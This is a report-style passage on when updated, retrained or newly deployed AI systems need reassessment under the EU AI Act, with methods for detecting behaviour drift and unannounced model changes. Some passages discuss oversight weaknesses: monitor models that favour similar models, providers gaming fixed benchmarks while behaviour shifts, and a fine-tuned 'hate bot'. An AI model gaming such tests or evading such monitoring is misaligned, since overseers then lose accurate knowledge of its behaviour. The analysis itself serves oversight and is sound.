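**Retraining on fresh data.** HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the initial assessment described the schedule, the data and the tests for each group, a version that passes those tests is a planned change. Otherwise, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the shift affects compliance with the Act's data and accuracy requirements, for which the Act sets no numerical threshold. The exception for systems that keep learning probably does not apply, because HR staff start the retraining by hand rather than the system adapting automatically.

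**Changing the scoring weights.** HR uses the vendor's settings screen to change how the tool weighs different qualities and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people may get interviews. If HR doubled the weight on unbroken employment, for example, applicants who had taken years off to raise children would rank lower. The vendor must have expected customers to use the settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. It could avoid the problem by testing a range of settings and preventing customers from choosing settings outside it.

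**Replacing the underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the change significantly affects predictive accuracy. This is the hardest change to call routine. An initial assessment can include a planned replacement and set the tests for the new model, but those tests cannot be run until the model exists. If the assessment did not mention a replacement, a new one seems necessary even if overall accuracy has improved, because accuracy may have fallen for some applicants. The vendor also has to know that the model has changed, and it may not if its own supplier updates the model without notice.

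Before it releases the new model, the vendor may want to try it on real applicants. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an A/B test, in which a live service sends randomly chosen users to the new version, could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. If a vendor sent one applicant in twenty to the new model without disclosing it, the authority might treat the test as an unassessed release.

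Small updates can also add up, as they can in medical devices. The definition refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, so the version first assessed seems to be the right one to compare with, but the definition doesn't specify when to make the comparison. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' costs. Those costs should be modest if the provider has kept its original test set, since running it once on the current version would reveal most of the drift.

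### A permitted update in a hospital

CERRE's other main case involves four high-risk systems from different vendors. A hospital has connected them so that the output of one feeds into the next:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm limits for patients whom A rates as high-risk and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff face fewer false alarms.
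- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's results.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. Systems B and C have not been modified, but they may now receive ratings outside the range their vendors validated them for, and C may perform worse as a result.

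A better System A could cause this. Suppose the old version rated 300 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, including 100 elderly patients whose risk it overestimated. The new version moves those 100 to the low-risk group.

| Group | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 700 patients, 14 with complications (2.0%) | 800 patients, 20 with complications (2.5%) |
| High-risk | 300 patients, 60 with complications (20%) | 200 patients, 54 with complications (27%) |

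The total number of patients with complications is 74 in each column, but the complication rate has risen in both groups because the 100 patients who moved are healthier than the rest of the high-risk group and less healthy than the original low-risk group. System C's looser limits were acceptable for a group in which 2 per cent had complications. They now apply to a riskier group, and the alarm may go off later than before for the six moved patients who get complications.

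No vendor has made a substantial modification, although the combined system carries a different risk. The Act's definition covers changes to "an AI system", and CERRE says it is unclear how to apply it when the risk comes from several systems interacting. The vendors of B and C may not hear of the update, because the Act has few rules on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other.

The hospital is best placed to act because only it can see all four systems. It could check B and C after any update to System A, and require A's vendor by contract to give notice before recalibrating. Before switching over, it could also run System C on past patients' records using the new ratings to see how many alarms would have come later.

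### When the customer becomes the provider

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(b), as long as the system remains high-risk. In the recruitment case, the retailer would replace the vendor as provider of the modified tool and would need to carry out the conformity assessment, prepare the technical documentation and manage the risks. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, warn that deployers can become providers without knowing it. An HR department that adds a data source, for example, is unlikely to think of itself as an AI provider.

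The retailer would also lack much of the evidence it needed, such as how the vendor chose the training data. Article 25(2) therefore requires the vendor, as the original provider, to supply the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is still unclear how much a vendor must disclose and how far it can protect trade secrets.

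According to CERRE, the AI Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider could therefore keep sending updates without knowing what the customer has changed, and neither company would have tested the updates with those changes.

### Modified general-purpose models

A separate test applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built by companies into their own products. A company that fine-tunes such a model (trains it further on its own data) may become the provider of a modified model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models.

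The guidelines use computing power as an indicator of such a change. A modifier becomes a provider if

*compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.*

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

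Few companies will come near one third of the original training compute. When a company fine-tunes a whole model, the compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), reaching one third would take about 5 trillion tokens. A typical fine-tuning dataset has 50 million, a hundred thousand times fewer.

But a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech to produce a "hate bot". They argue that modifiers must sometimes count as providers, because otherwise nobody would have to assess the new risk. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system. The one-third test reopens much of this gap, because fine-tuning on hate speech would fall far below the threshold.

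Hacker (European University Viadrina) and Holweg (Oxford) call compute thresholds "a crude instrument", though they are discussing a different threshold, one that helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. They note that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, may soon make high thresholds obsolete. But they also consider the alternatives crude, including benchmark scores and parameter counts, and they value a clear line that companies can check.

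The proposal for modified models combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an examination of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. The rules would then cover the hate bot because of its foreseeable effects, however little computing power went into it. The company making the change would presumably do the scanning, though, and it has an incentive to find nothing serious. Even so, a regulator could challenge a written scan, whereas a compute threshold alone would exempt any modification below one third.

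The answer may also affect who pays for damage. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released after 9 December 2026.

### Start dates and older systems

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from these dates:

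- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as released once its first unit is. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in October 2027 can keep selling the same tool in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. If the vendor then changes the design significantly, it must meet all the requirements, including a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

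The Act does not define a "significant change" in design. The definition of substantial modification is little help, because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and an older system never had one. The Omnibus's preamble is inconsistent, since it allows sales to continue "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged" but then makes the duty to comply depend on a significant change. A vendor that relies on the exemption will have trouble showing later that a change was minor unless it keeps a dated record of the design on the start date.

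The exemption may also encourage vendors to release products just before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. Replacing an ageing model would probably count as a significant change, so the vendor of an old recruitment tool could save money by keeping the less accurate model.

### The missing guidelines

The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. A footnote in its May *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mentions that separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation, including on when someone who modifies a system becomes a provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was consulting on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and listed nothing on modifications.

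Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists one published standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, three months before the first start date.

CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also proposes sorting changes by where they occur:

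| Where the change occurs | CERRE's examples |
|---|---|
| The model | Fine-tuning on different data, distillation, new types of input |
| The rest of the system | New tools or data sources, a system prompt that unlocks new abilities |
| The safeguards | Reconfigured filters, different safety thresholds |
| The organisation | Different arrangements for human oversight, a new party responsible for monitoring |

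The last row is the most open to dispute, because a provider could argue that new oversight arrangements do not change "an AI system" if the software stays the same. But human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and a recruitment tool that passed its assessment because a person checked every rejection is a different system in practice once nobody checks them.

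## How can one measure whether behaviour has changed enough?

No accepted figure exists for how much an AI system's behaviour may change before someone has to reassess it. An organisation can compare the old and new versions on the same test cases, and it can monitor the system in use, for example by counting complaints. Either way it must choose a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more real changes but produces more false alarms. The organisation can use statistics to estimate how many of each to expect, but which balance is acceptable depends on what the system does.

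### Why averages mislead

The simplest method is to compare the average scores of the old and new versions of a system, but this can miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose each version answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly. The two versions may fail on the same 20 questions or on entirely different ones. In the second case, 40 answers have switched between right and wrong, while the average has stayed at 80 per cent.

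Ferrario and Hatherley describe a fictional case in which a hospital network upgrades its CT scanner software, and the provider of a stroke-triage system retrains its model on newer scans to compensate. Overall accuracy improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. A reviewer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these changes and approved the update.

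### Comparing two versions directly

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers when a modified model has changed so much that the EU should treat it as a new one. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but outside experts wrote it and the Commission does not endorse their conclusions. They propose two ways to measure behaviour directly.

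One way is to compare capability profiles. A profile gives the model a level in each of four cognitive domains, based on how often it succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences between their levels, ignoring signs. If a model moves from levels 4, 4, 3, 3 to levels 5, 4, 3, 2, the distance is 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it adds up over successive updates, so a series of small declines is counted in full. The sum treats gains and losses alike, so someone still has to check whether each level rose or fell.

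The other way is to compare the two versions' answers question by question. For this the study recommends a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, and CAPA corrects for this:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

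The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

Take the two versions that each score 80 per cent, and suppose that every question has four options. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions. Both would be wrong on 4 per cent, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options in a third of those cases, which adds 1.3 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3 per cent. CAPA then separates three situations that the average cannot tell apart:

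| Where the two versions fail | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 questions, with the same wrong answers | 100% | 1.00 |
| The same 20 questions, with different wrong answers | 80% | 0.42 |
| 20 different questions each | 60% | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, would give the middle row a perfect 1, because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ.

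The table uses only the option that each version chose. CAPA normally uses the probability that the model gives to every option, so it also detects changes in confidence. With probabilities, an unchanged model can score below 1 against itself. By the formula, a model that gives the right option a probability of 80 per cent on every question, and splits the rest evenly among the other options, scores 0 against itself. A team setting a threshold should therefore compare the old version with itself first, and judge the new version against that score.

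Comparing capability profiles and comparing answers question by question can give different results. Two models with identical profiles may fail on different questions. Conversely, a new version may improve sharply at the difficulty level just above the old version's capability level and give the same answers as before at every other level. Its capability level then rises even though few answers have changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models, which are defined by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and think question-by-question comparison suits narrower changes.

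That reasoning favours the question-by-question comparison for a product with one job, such as the support agent. A profile would also miss a change in what the agent tends to do. For example, a new system prompt could make the agent quicker to grant refunds without changing its capabilities. The study notes this gap and leaves profiles of a model's tendencies to later work.

CAPA was designed for multiple-choice questions, and the support agent writes free text. The firm could instead store 500 past conversations, mark each version's replies as acceptable or not, and count the conversations where the mark changes. It should run the old version twice to see how much the marks vary without an update. If 10 marks change between the old version's two runs and 60 change between the old version and the new one, about 50 of those changes need an explanation, even if the pass rate hasn't moved.

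A language model used as a marker may favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). Those models are now old, but the firm can check its own marker for the same bias by having people mark a sample of the answers.

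### Measuring the modification instead

Testing behaviour takes time, so a quicker approach is to measure how much someone modified the model and infer how much its behaviour changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several possible measures: the money and computing power spent, the amount and variety of data used, and the strength of the alteration. The EU's one-third compute test for modified models is a proxy of this kind.

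These proxies are weak, partly because some changes barely register on them. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, needs no new data and almost no computing power, but it can make answers worse. The direction of a change also matters, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Finally, training methods differ in how far they move a model's weights in the same number of steps, so a rule that counted steps would treat very different changes as equal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model in two ways, once by updating all its weights and once by LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead. Full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA after one step, and 250 times as far after 256 steps.

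Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing a proxy experimentally before anyone relies on it, though they do not run the experiments themselves. Researchers would take one type of modification, vary its strength, apply it to several models and measure how far the capability profiles move. For quantisation, they might store the weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits. A threshold on strength would make sense only if strength reliably predicted the movement.

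It also expresses doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. A plan for predetermined changes therefore needs tests of the retrained model as well as a limit on the new training data.

### Why the study sets no threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold, because they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. The right threshold depends on how much regulatory work a modification should trigger, which is a question of law and policy. They also lacked data on how many modified models each threshold would cover. Without such data, a regulator could easily choose a figure that covers nearly every update or hardly any.

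A single organisation can judge this more easily because it knows what depends on the system's answers. Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and the average refund is €40. If a new version wrongly pays one more request in every hundred, it costs the tenants about €4,000 a month, and they can decide whether to accept that. The firm might tolerate a few more clumsy replies in the test set, but no new case in which the agent reads another tenant's records. A single threshold for all errors would either block harmless updates or let serious errors through.

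The threshold for telling people about a change can also be lower than the threshold for reassessing it. Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring the system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and robustness, and calculating how far each update has moved it from the version first deployed. When the distance passes a set value, the provider tells users, even though the system is still within its approved limits. In the stroke case, doctors might see a short notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. The rule works only if the measurements include results for elderly patients, because a distance calculated from overall accuracy alone would hardly have changed.

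### Changes that nobody announces

A deployer can compare two versions of a system only if it knows the system has changed. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect changes. A language model gives each possible next token a probability before writing one, and some suppliers return these probabilities to customers. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply.

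The readings vary a little even when the model has not changed, because servers process requests in batches and on different hardware. The method therefore compares the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. In laboratory tests on five open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year.

They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten suppliers, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the weights are published. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. No supplier confirmed any of the 37. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

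A test this sensitive finds changes that do not matter. One of the 37 changes it found appears to be a superficial change in how the supplier converts text to tokens, with the probabilities unaffected. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It is probably best used to signal when further testing is needed. If it detects a change, the support-agent firm reruns its 500 conversations and uses the results to decide whether to consider reassessment.

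Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for the rest. The method searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model sharply alters the output, then monitors the replies to those prompts. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the replies.

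Suppliers could make this detection unnecessary by disclosing their changes. Abraham and Bucknall scored suppliers' disclosure, with 29 questions for the nine companies described earlier and four more for seven hosts, which are services that run other companies' models. The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points. OpenAI had the most points, 23. Cohere had 22 but a slightly higher percentage, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

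Eight of the nine publish a changelog. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe changes in how existing versions behave, and two flag changes that affect safety. A customer who reads every entry will therefore learn about new models and prices, but may not learn that an existing model has started to refuse different requests.

Outsiders cannot use safety reports to measure whether behaviour has changed, because they cannot match any report to the model on offer. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers could request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, and nothing public shows whether the two are the same. Anthropic comes closest by naming a fixed snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

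The technical obstacle seems small, at least for models with published weights. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files. A tester who records the code can later check whether the files have changed. Contracts are another obstacle, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith.

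### Three kinds of trigger

Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and perhaps reconsider its legal classification |
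| Drift | A large enough shift in the pattern of replies to many fixed prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing power per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has edited a prompt and needs no statistics to prove it. It would also cover changes that current rules tend to miss because they focus on model weights. But disclosure seems too little for some of these changes, since replacing a safety classifier could do more harm than a change that modestly shifts a benchmark score. The proposal would work better if it also required the provider to rerun the capability and drift tests after every component change.

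The other two triggers need numerical thresholds, but the paper sets none. It leaves open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the thresholds, and predicts that providers will contest both.

Abraham and Bucknall concede that any numerical threshold gives providers a reason to game it. A provider that knows the test questions can keep its model's scores on them steady while the model's other behaviour changes. Changing the questions regularly would help, as would giving qualified outsiders private tests, but Abraham and Bucknall do not expect either to solve the problem. If the questions change, this year's scores cannot be compared with last year's unless somebody can still run the old version of the model, so providers would have to keep old snapshots available to testers.

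### An alarm for complaints

Pre-release tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. For the rest, the firm needs a signal from actual use, such as confirmed complaints. Suppose the support agent normally causes two complaints a month. In some months it will cause four or five by chance, so the firm has to decide how many should raise an alarm.

If complaints arrive independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each monthly count. With an average of λ a month, the chance of exactly *n* complaints is

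*P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!*

The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of every count at or above the alarm level. λ is 2 for a normal month and 6 if the rate has tripled.

| Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one month | Chance of catching a tripled rate in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 complaints | 5.3% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 complaints | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |
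| 8 complaints | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

An alarm set at six complaints a month will give a false alarm about once in five years, but it will miss a tripled rate in nearly half of the months in which it occurs. Lowering the threshold to five raises the false alarms to about one every 19 months and catches the tripled rate in 71 per cent of those months. For one agent, five looks like the better choice. When the alarm goes off, someone first reads the five complaints, which takes about an hour. Leaving a faulty agent in service for another month could do far more harm than a false alarm.

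The calculation depends on knowing the normal rate, and a new system has little history. If the estimate of two complaints a month comes from 12 complaints in six months, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to three and a half. If it is really three, an alarm set at six will go off in 8.4 per cent of normal months, five times as often as planned. The normal rate also changes with traffic. If twice as many shoppers use the agent in December, four complaints is normal for that month.

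### Two hundred systems

The balance changes for an organisation that monitors many systems. If a large company runs 200 agents with the same complaint rate and nothing is wrong with any of them, an alarm set at six complaints will still produce an average of 3.3 false alarms a month, and an alarm set at five will produce 10.5.

Suppose that one of the 200 agents has gone wrong and its complaints have tripled. If the alarm is set at six complaints, only about one alarm in seven that month will be for that agent, and at five complaints the share falls to about one in sixteen. Staff who investigate fifteen false alarms for every real one will probably start to skim them. Raising the alarm to eight complaints cuts the false alarms to about one every five months, but then the company catches the faulty agent in only a quarter of months.

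The same arithmetic applies to one system with many or very frequent measurements. A test that wrongly reports a change 5 per cent of the time will do so about once a day if it runs every hour. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change in their hourly data only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

### Adding up the evidence

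A monthly count loses information because it restarts from zero each month. Five complaints in late May and five in early June would not reach a threshold of six in either month, although ten in a few weeks is alarming. Sequential tests avoid this by carrying the evidence forward. The best known is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s.

Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, gives settings for a version that uses the time between events. After each complaint, the firm updates a running total:

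*new total = old total + k − days since the last complaint*

If the total falls below zero, the firm resets it to zero. If it exceeds a limit *h*, the chart signals an alarm. For an agent that normally draws a complaint every 15 days, one of Bourke's settings for detecting a tripled rate gives a *k* of about 9 days and an *h* of about 33. Complaints 15 days apart each lower the total by six (9 − 15), so it stays near zero. Complaints five days apart each raise it by four (9 − 5), so nine in a row take it from zero to 36, which is above the limit.

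The table compares the monthly counts with this chart and a stricter one from the same source. The figures for monthly counts assume that the rate triples at the start of a month and that the company checks the count at the end of that month.

| Rule | False alarms a month across 200 agents | Average time to catch a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 complaints in a month | 10.5 | 1.4 months |
| 6 complaints in a month | 3.3 | 1.8 months |
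| 8 complaints in a month | 0.2 | 3.9 months |
| CUSUM, 150 complaints between false alarms | 2.7 | 1.5 months |
| CUSUM, 2,000 complaints between false alarms | 0.2 | 2.4 months |

A firm with one agent loses little by using a simple count instead of a chart. The chart's advantage is substantial for 200 agents, because the stricter chart detects the faulty agent six weeks sooner than a monthly limit of eight, with about as few false alarms.

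Someone using CUSUM still has to decide how many false alarms to accept and what size of change to look for. Software can then do the calculations. For example, *AIM-CU*, a tool for monitoring medical AI, uses the acceptable false-alarm rate to calculate the settings and estimates how long a given decline would go unnoticed.

Both the monthly count and the chart assume that complaints arrive independently, but they often don't. One broken help page can produce six complaints in an afternoon. Bourke found that a chart designed to run for 100 events between false alarms ran for only 38 when events were moderately clustered. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related concern that a language model's interactions may depend on earlier ones. The firm can reduce the problem by counting causes instead of complaints, so that the broken help page counts once.

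### What to count

Choosing the wrong measure does more damage than choosing a slightly wrong threshold. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), monitoring that closely matches the coming change will detect it quickly, while monitoring that matches it poorly may have almost no chance of detecting it. For example, shoppers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly any complain about receiving one by mistake, so complaints might even fall if an update made the agent too generous.

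A measure of what the system does can catch such a change without waiting for anyone to object. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to an AI model that looks for breast cancer. It tracked the share of scans that the model called negative, which requires no knowledge of who had cancer. When that share shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the shift within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. A slow decline would be harder to catch. The support-agent firm could likewise chart the daily share of requests that end in a refund, and it would have thousands of data points a month instead of two.

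A change in that share does not show that the agent has become worse. If a tenant sold a batch of faulty kettles, for example, more refunds are correct. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that a hospital respond to an alarm by looking for the root cause before deciding what, if anything, to correct. The firm can do the same by checking traffic, clusters and recent changes, then rerunning the stored conversations. If the kettles explain the rise, the approval stands. If nothing outside the agent explains it, the person responsible has to decide whether to reassess. Some events are severe enough that the firm should not wait for a second one.

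## When does a new country, customer group or use call for reassessment?

A system can need a new approval decision even if its software hasn't changed, because the original approval also depended on where the system would run, who would use it and for what. Expansion can undermine that approval if a different law applies, if the system reaches people the approver did not consider, or if it works less well in another language, population or setting. A lawyer can find most legal differences by reading, but finding a drop in performance usually takes a test. Neither legal review nor performance testing will show whether the same mistake would hurt the new users more.

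### From Ireland to Spain and California

If the support-agent firm starts selling in Spain, much of its legal work carries over. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, an Annex III classification has the same effect in every EU country, apart from some national powers in areas such as education. An agent that is not high-risk in Ireland is therefore not high-risk in Spain. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has also applied across the EU since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). The GDPR and the shopper's right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days apply in both countries too.

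Consumer law still differs between countries. Spain gives shoppers a three-year legal guarantee on new goods but Ireland does not, so an answer about a broken kettle that is correct in Dublin may be wrong in Madrid. National authorities can also add requirements. The Italian competition authority, AGCM (2026), obtained commitments from chatbot companies to display permanent warnings in Italian that answers may be false.

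Selling in California changes more of the rules that apply. The EU AI Act does not govern sales there, but if the firm is based in Ireland, the GDPR still covers its handling of Californian shoppers' data. California's wiretapping law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording, and some courts have allowed claims where a chat supplier could use the transcripts for its own purposes. The firm stores past conversations to test new versions, so it would need to ask shoppers for consent or stop storing their conversations.

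| Expansion | What carries over | What the firm must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | AI Act classification, duty to disclose the AI, most GDPR work, 14-day right to cancel | Answers on guarantees, notices in Spanish, tests in Spanish, reviewers who read Spanish |
| California | GDPR duties if the firm is based in Ireland, separation of tenants' data, tests of general questions in English | Refund rules, state privacy law, consent to recording, a refund limit in dollars |

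The firm also needs to define when it has entered a country. An Irish tenant may already ship to Spain, in which case Spanish shoppers are using the agent even though the firm hasn't signed a Spanish customer. A trigger based only on new contracts would miss them. The firm could also reassess when, for example, at least 1 per cent of a month's conversations come from an unapproved country or are in an untested language.

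### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot worldwide in January 2025, and some regulators soon objected to how it handled personal data. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that downloads stopped in South Korea in February, after the authorities cited breaches of data-protection rules.

The South Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States. The problem was that DeepSeek had neither told users nor obtained their permission. The regulator's head of investigations makes this point in Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, noting that ChatGPT also transfers data abroad. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the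 privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English and left out details that Korean law requires. DeepSeek also claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but did not check users' ages at registration.

The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to one of the four companies, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. DeepSeek added an age check during the inspection. It then published a Korean privacy policy and accepted some of the recommendations, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

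When the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked how DeepSeek's chatbot used personal data, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover them. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced an immediate limit on their processing of Italian users' data and an investigation. The companies had removed the app from Italian stores, but Romano points out that people who had already registered could still use the service. Leaving an app store therefore does not necessarily end a deployment. DeepSeek later took part in the competition authority's case, where it agreed to invest in reducing false answers.

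A reviewer with a list of Korean requirements could have found the missing translation, age check and notice before launch. The case is therefore good evidence for checking local law when entering a country. Because none of the Korean findings concerned the quality of the model's answers, the case gives little indication of how often a model performs worse in a new country.

### Opening a chatbot to children

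A new customer group can change the harms a system might cause, even if the law and the language stay the same. A child may believe a confident wrong answer that an adult would question, or grow attached to a chatbot that an adult would treat as a tool.

Companies have both lowered and raised their age limits for chatbots. In May 2025 Google told parents that children under 13 would soon be able to use its Gemini chatbot through accounts that parents manage. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, applying its settings for teenagers when it was unsure.

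Regulators asked about the decisions behind such products as well as individual harms. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. The law excludes bots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover the support agent.

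The baseline should include the error rate of any age check used as a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its age estimator recognises 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. It would leave 10,000 minors with the adult version and restrict 45,000 adults. A rule that bans minors will not remove those 10,000, so the approver has to decide whether the adult version is safe enough for them.

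The support agent's baseline covers adults only. If a tenant that sells office furniture starts selling video games, the firm should reassess before the tenant connects the agent to the new shop. It should also reassess if conversations show that children already use the agent, for example because many shoppers mention a parent's bank card. The reassessment would include testing how the agent responds to a distressed child and whether it collects more personal details than a refund requires.

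Customer groups can also widen without any difference in age. In a variation on CERRE's recruitment case, the retailer's tool passes an assessment for entry-level shop jobs, and the retailer then uses it for every job it advertises. The retailer adds no data or functions, and the use is still recruitment. CERRE considers it unclear whether expanding within one listed use is a substantial modification, but thinks that moving from one listed use to another probably is. Whatever the legal answer, the retailer has a practical reason to test the tool first, because a tool that ranks shop assistants well may never have processed a finance director's CV.

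### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

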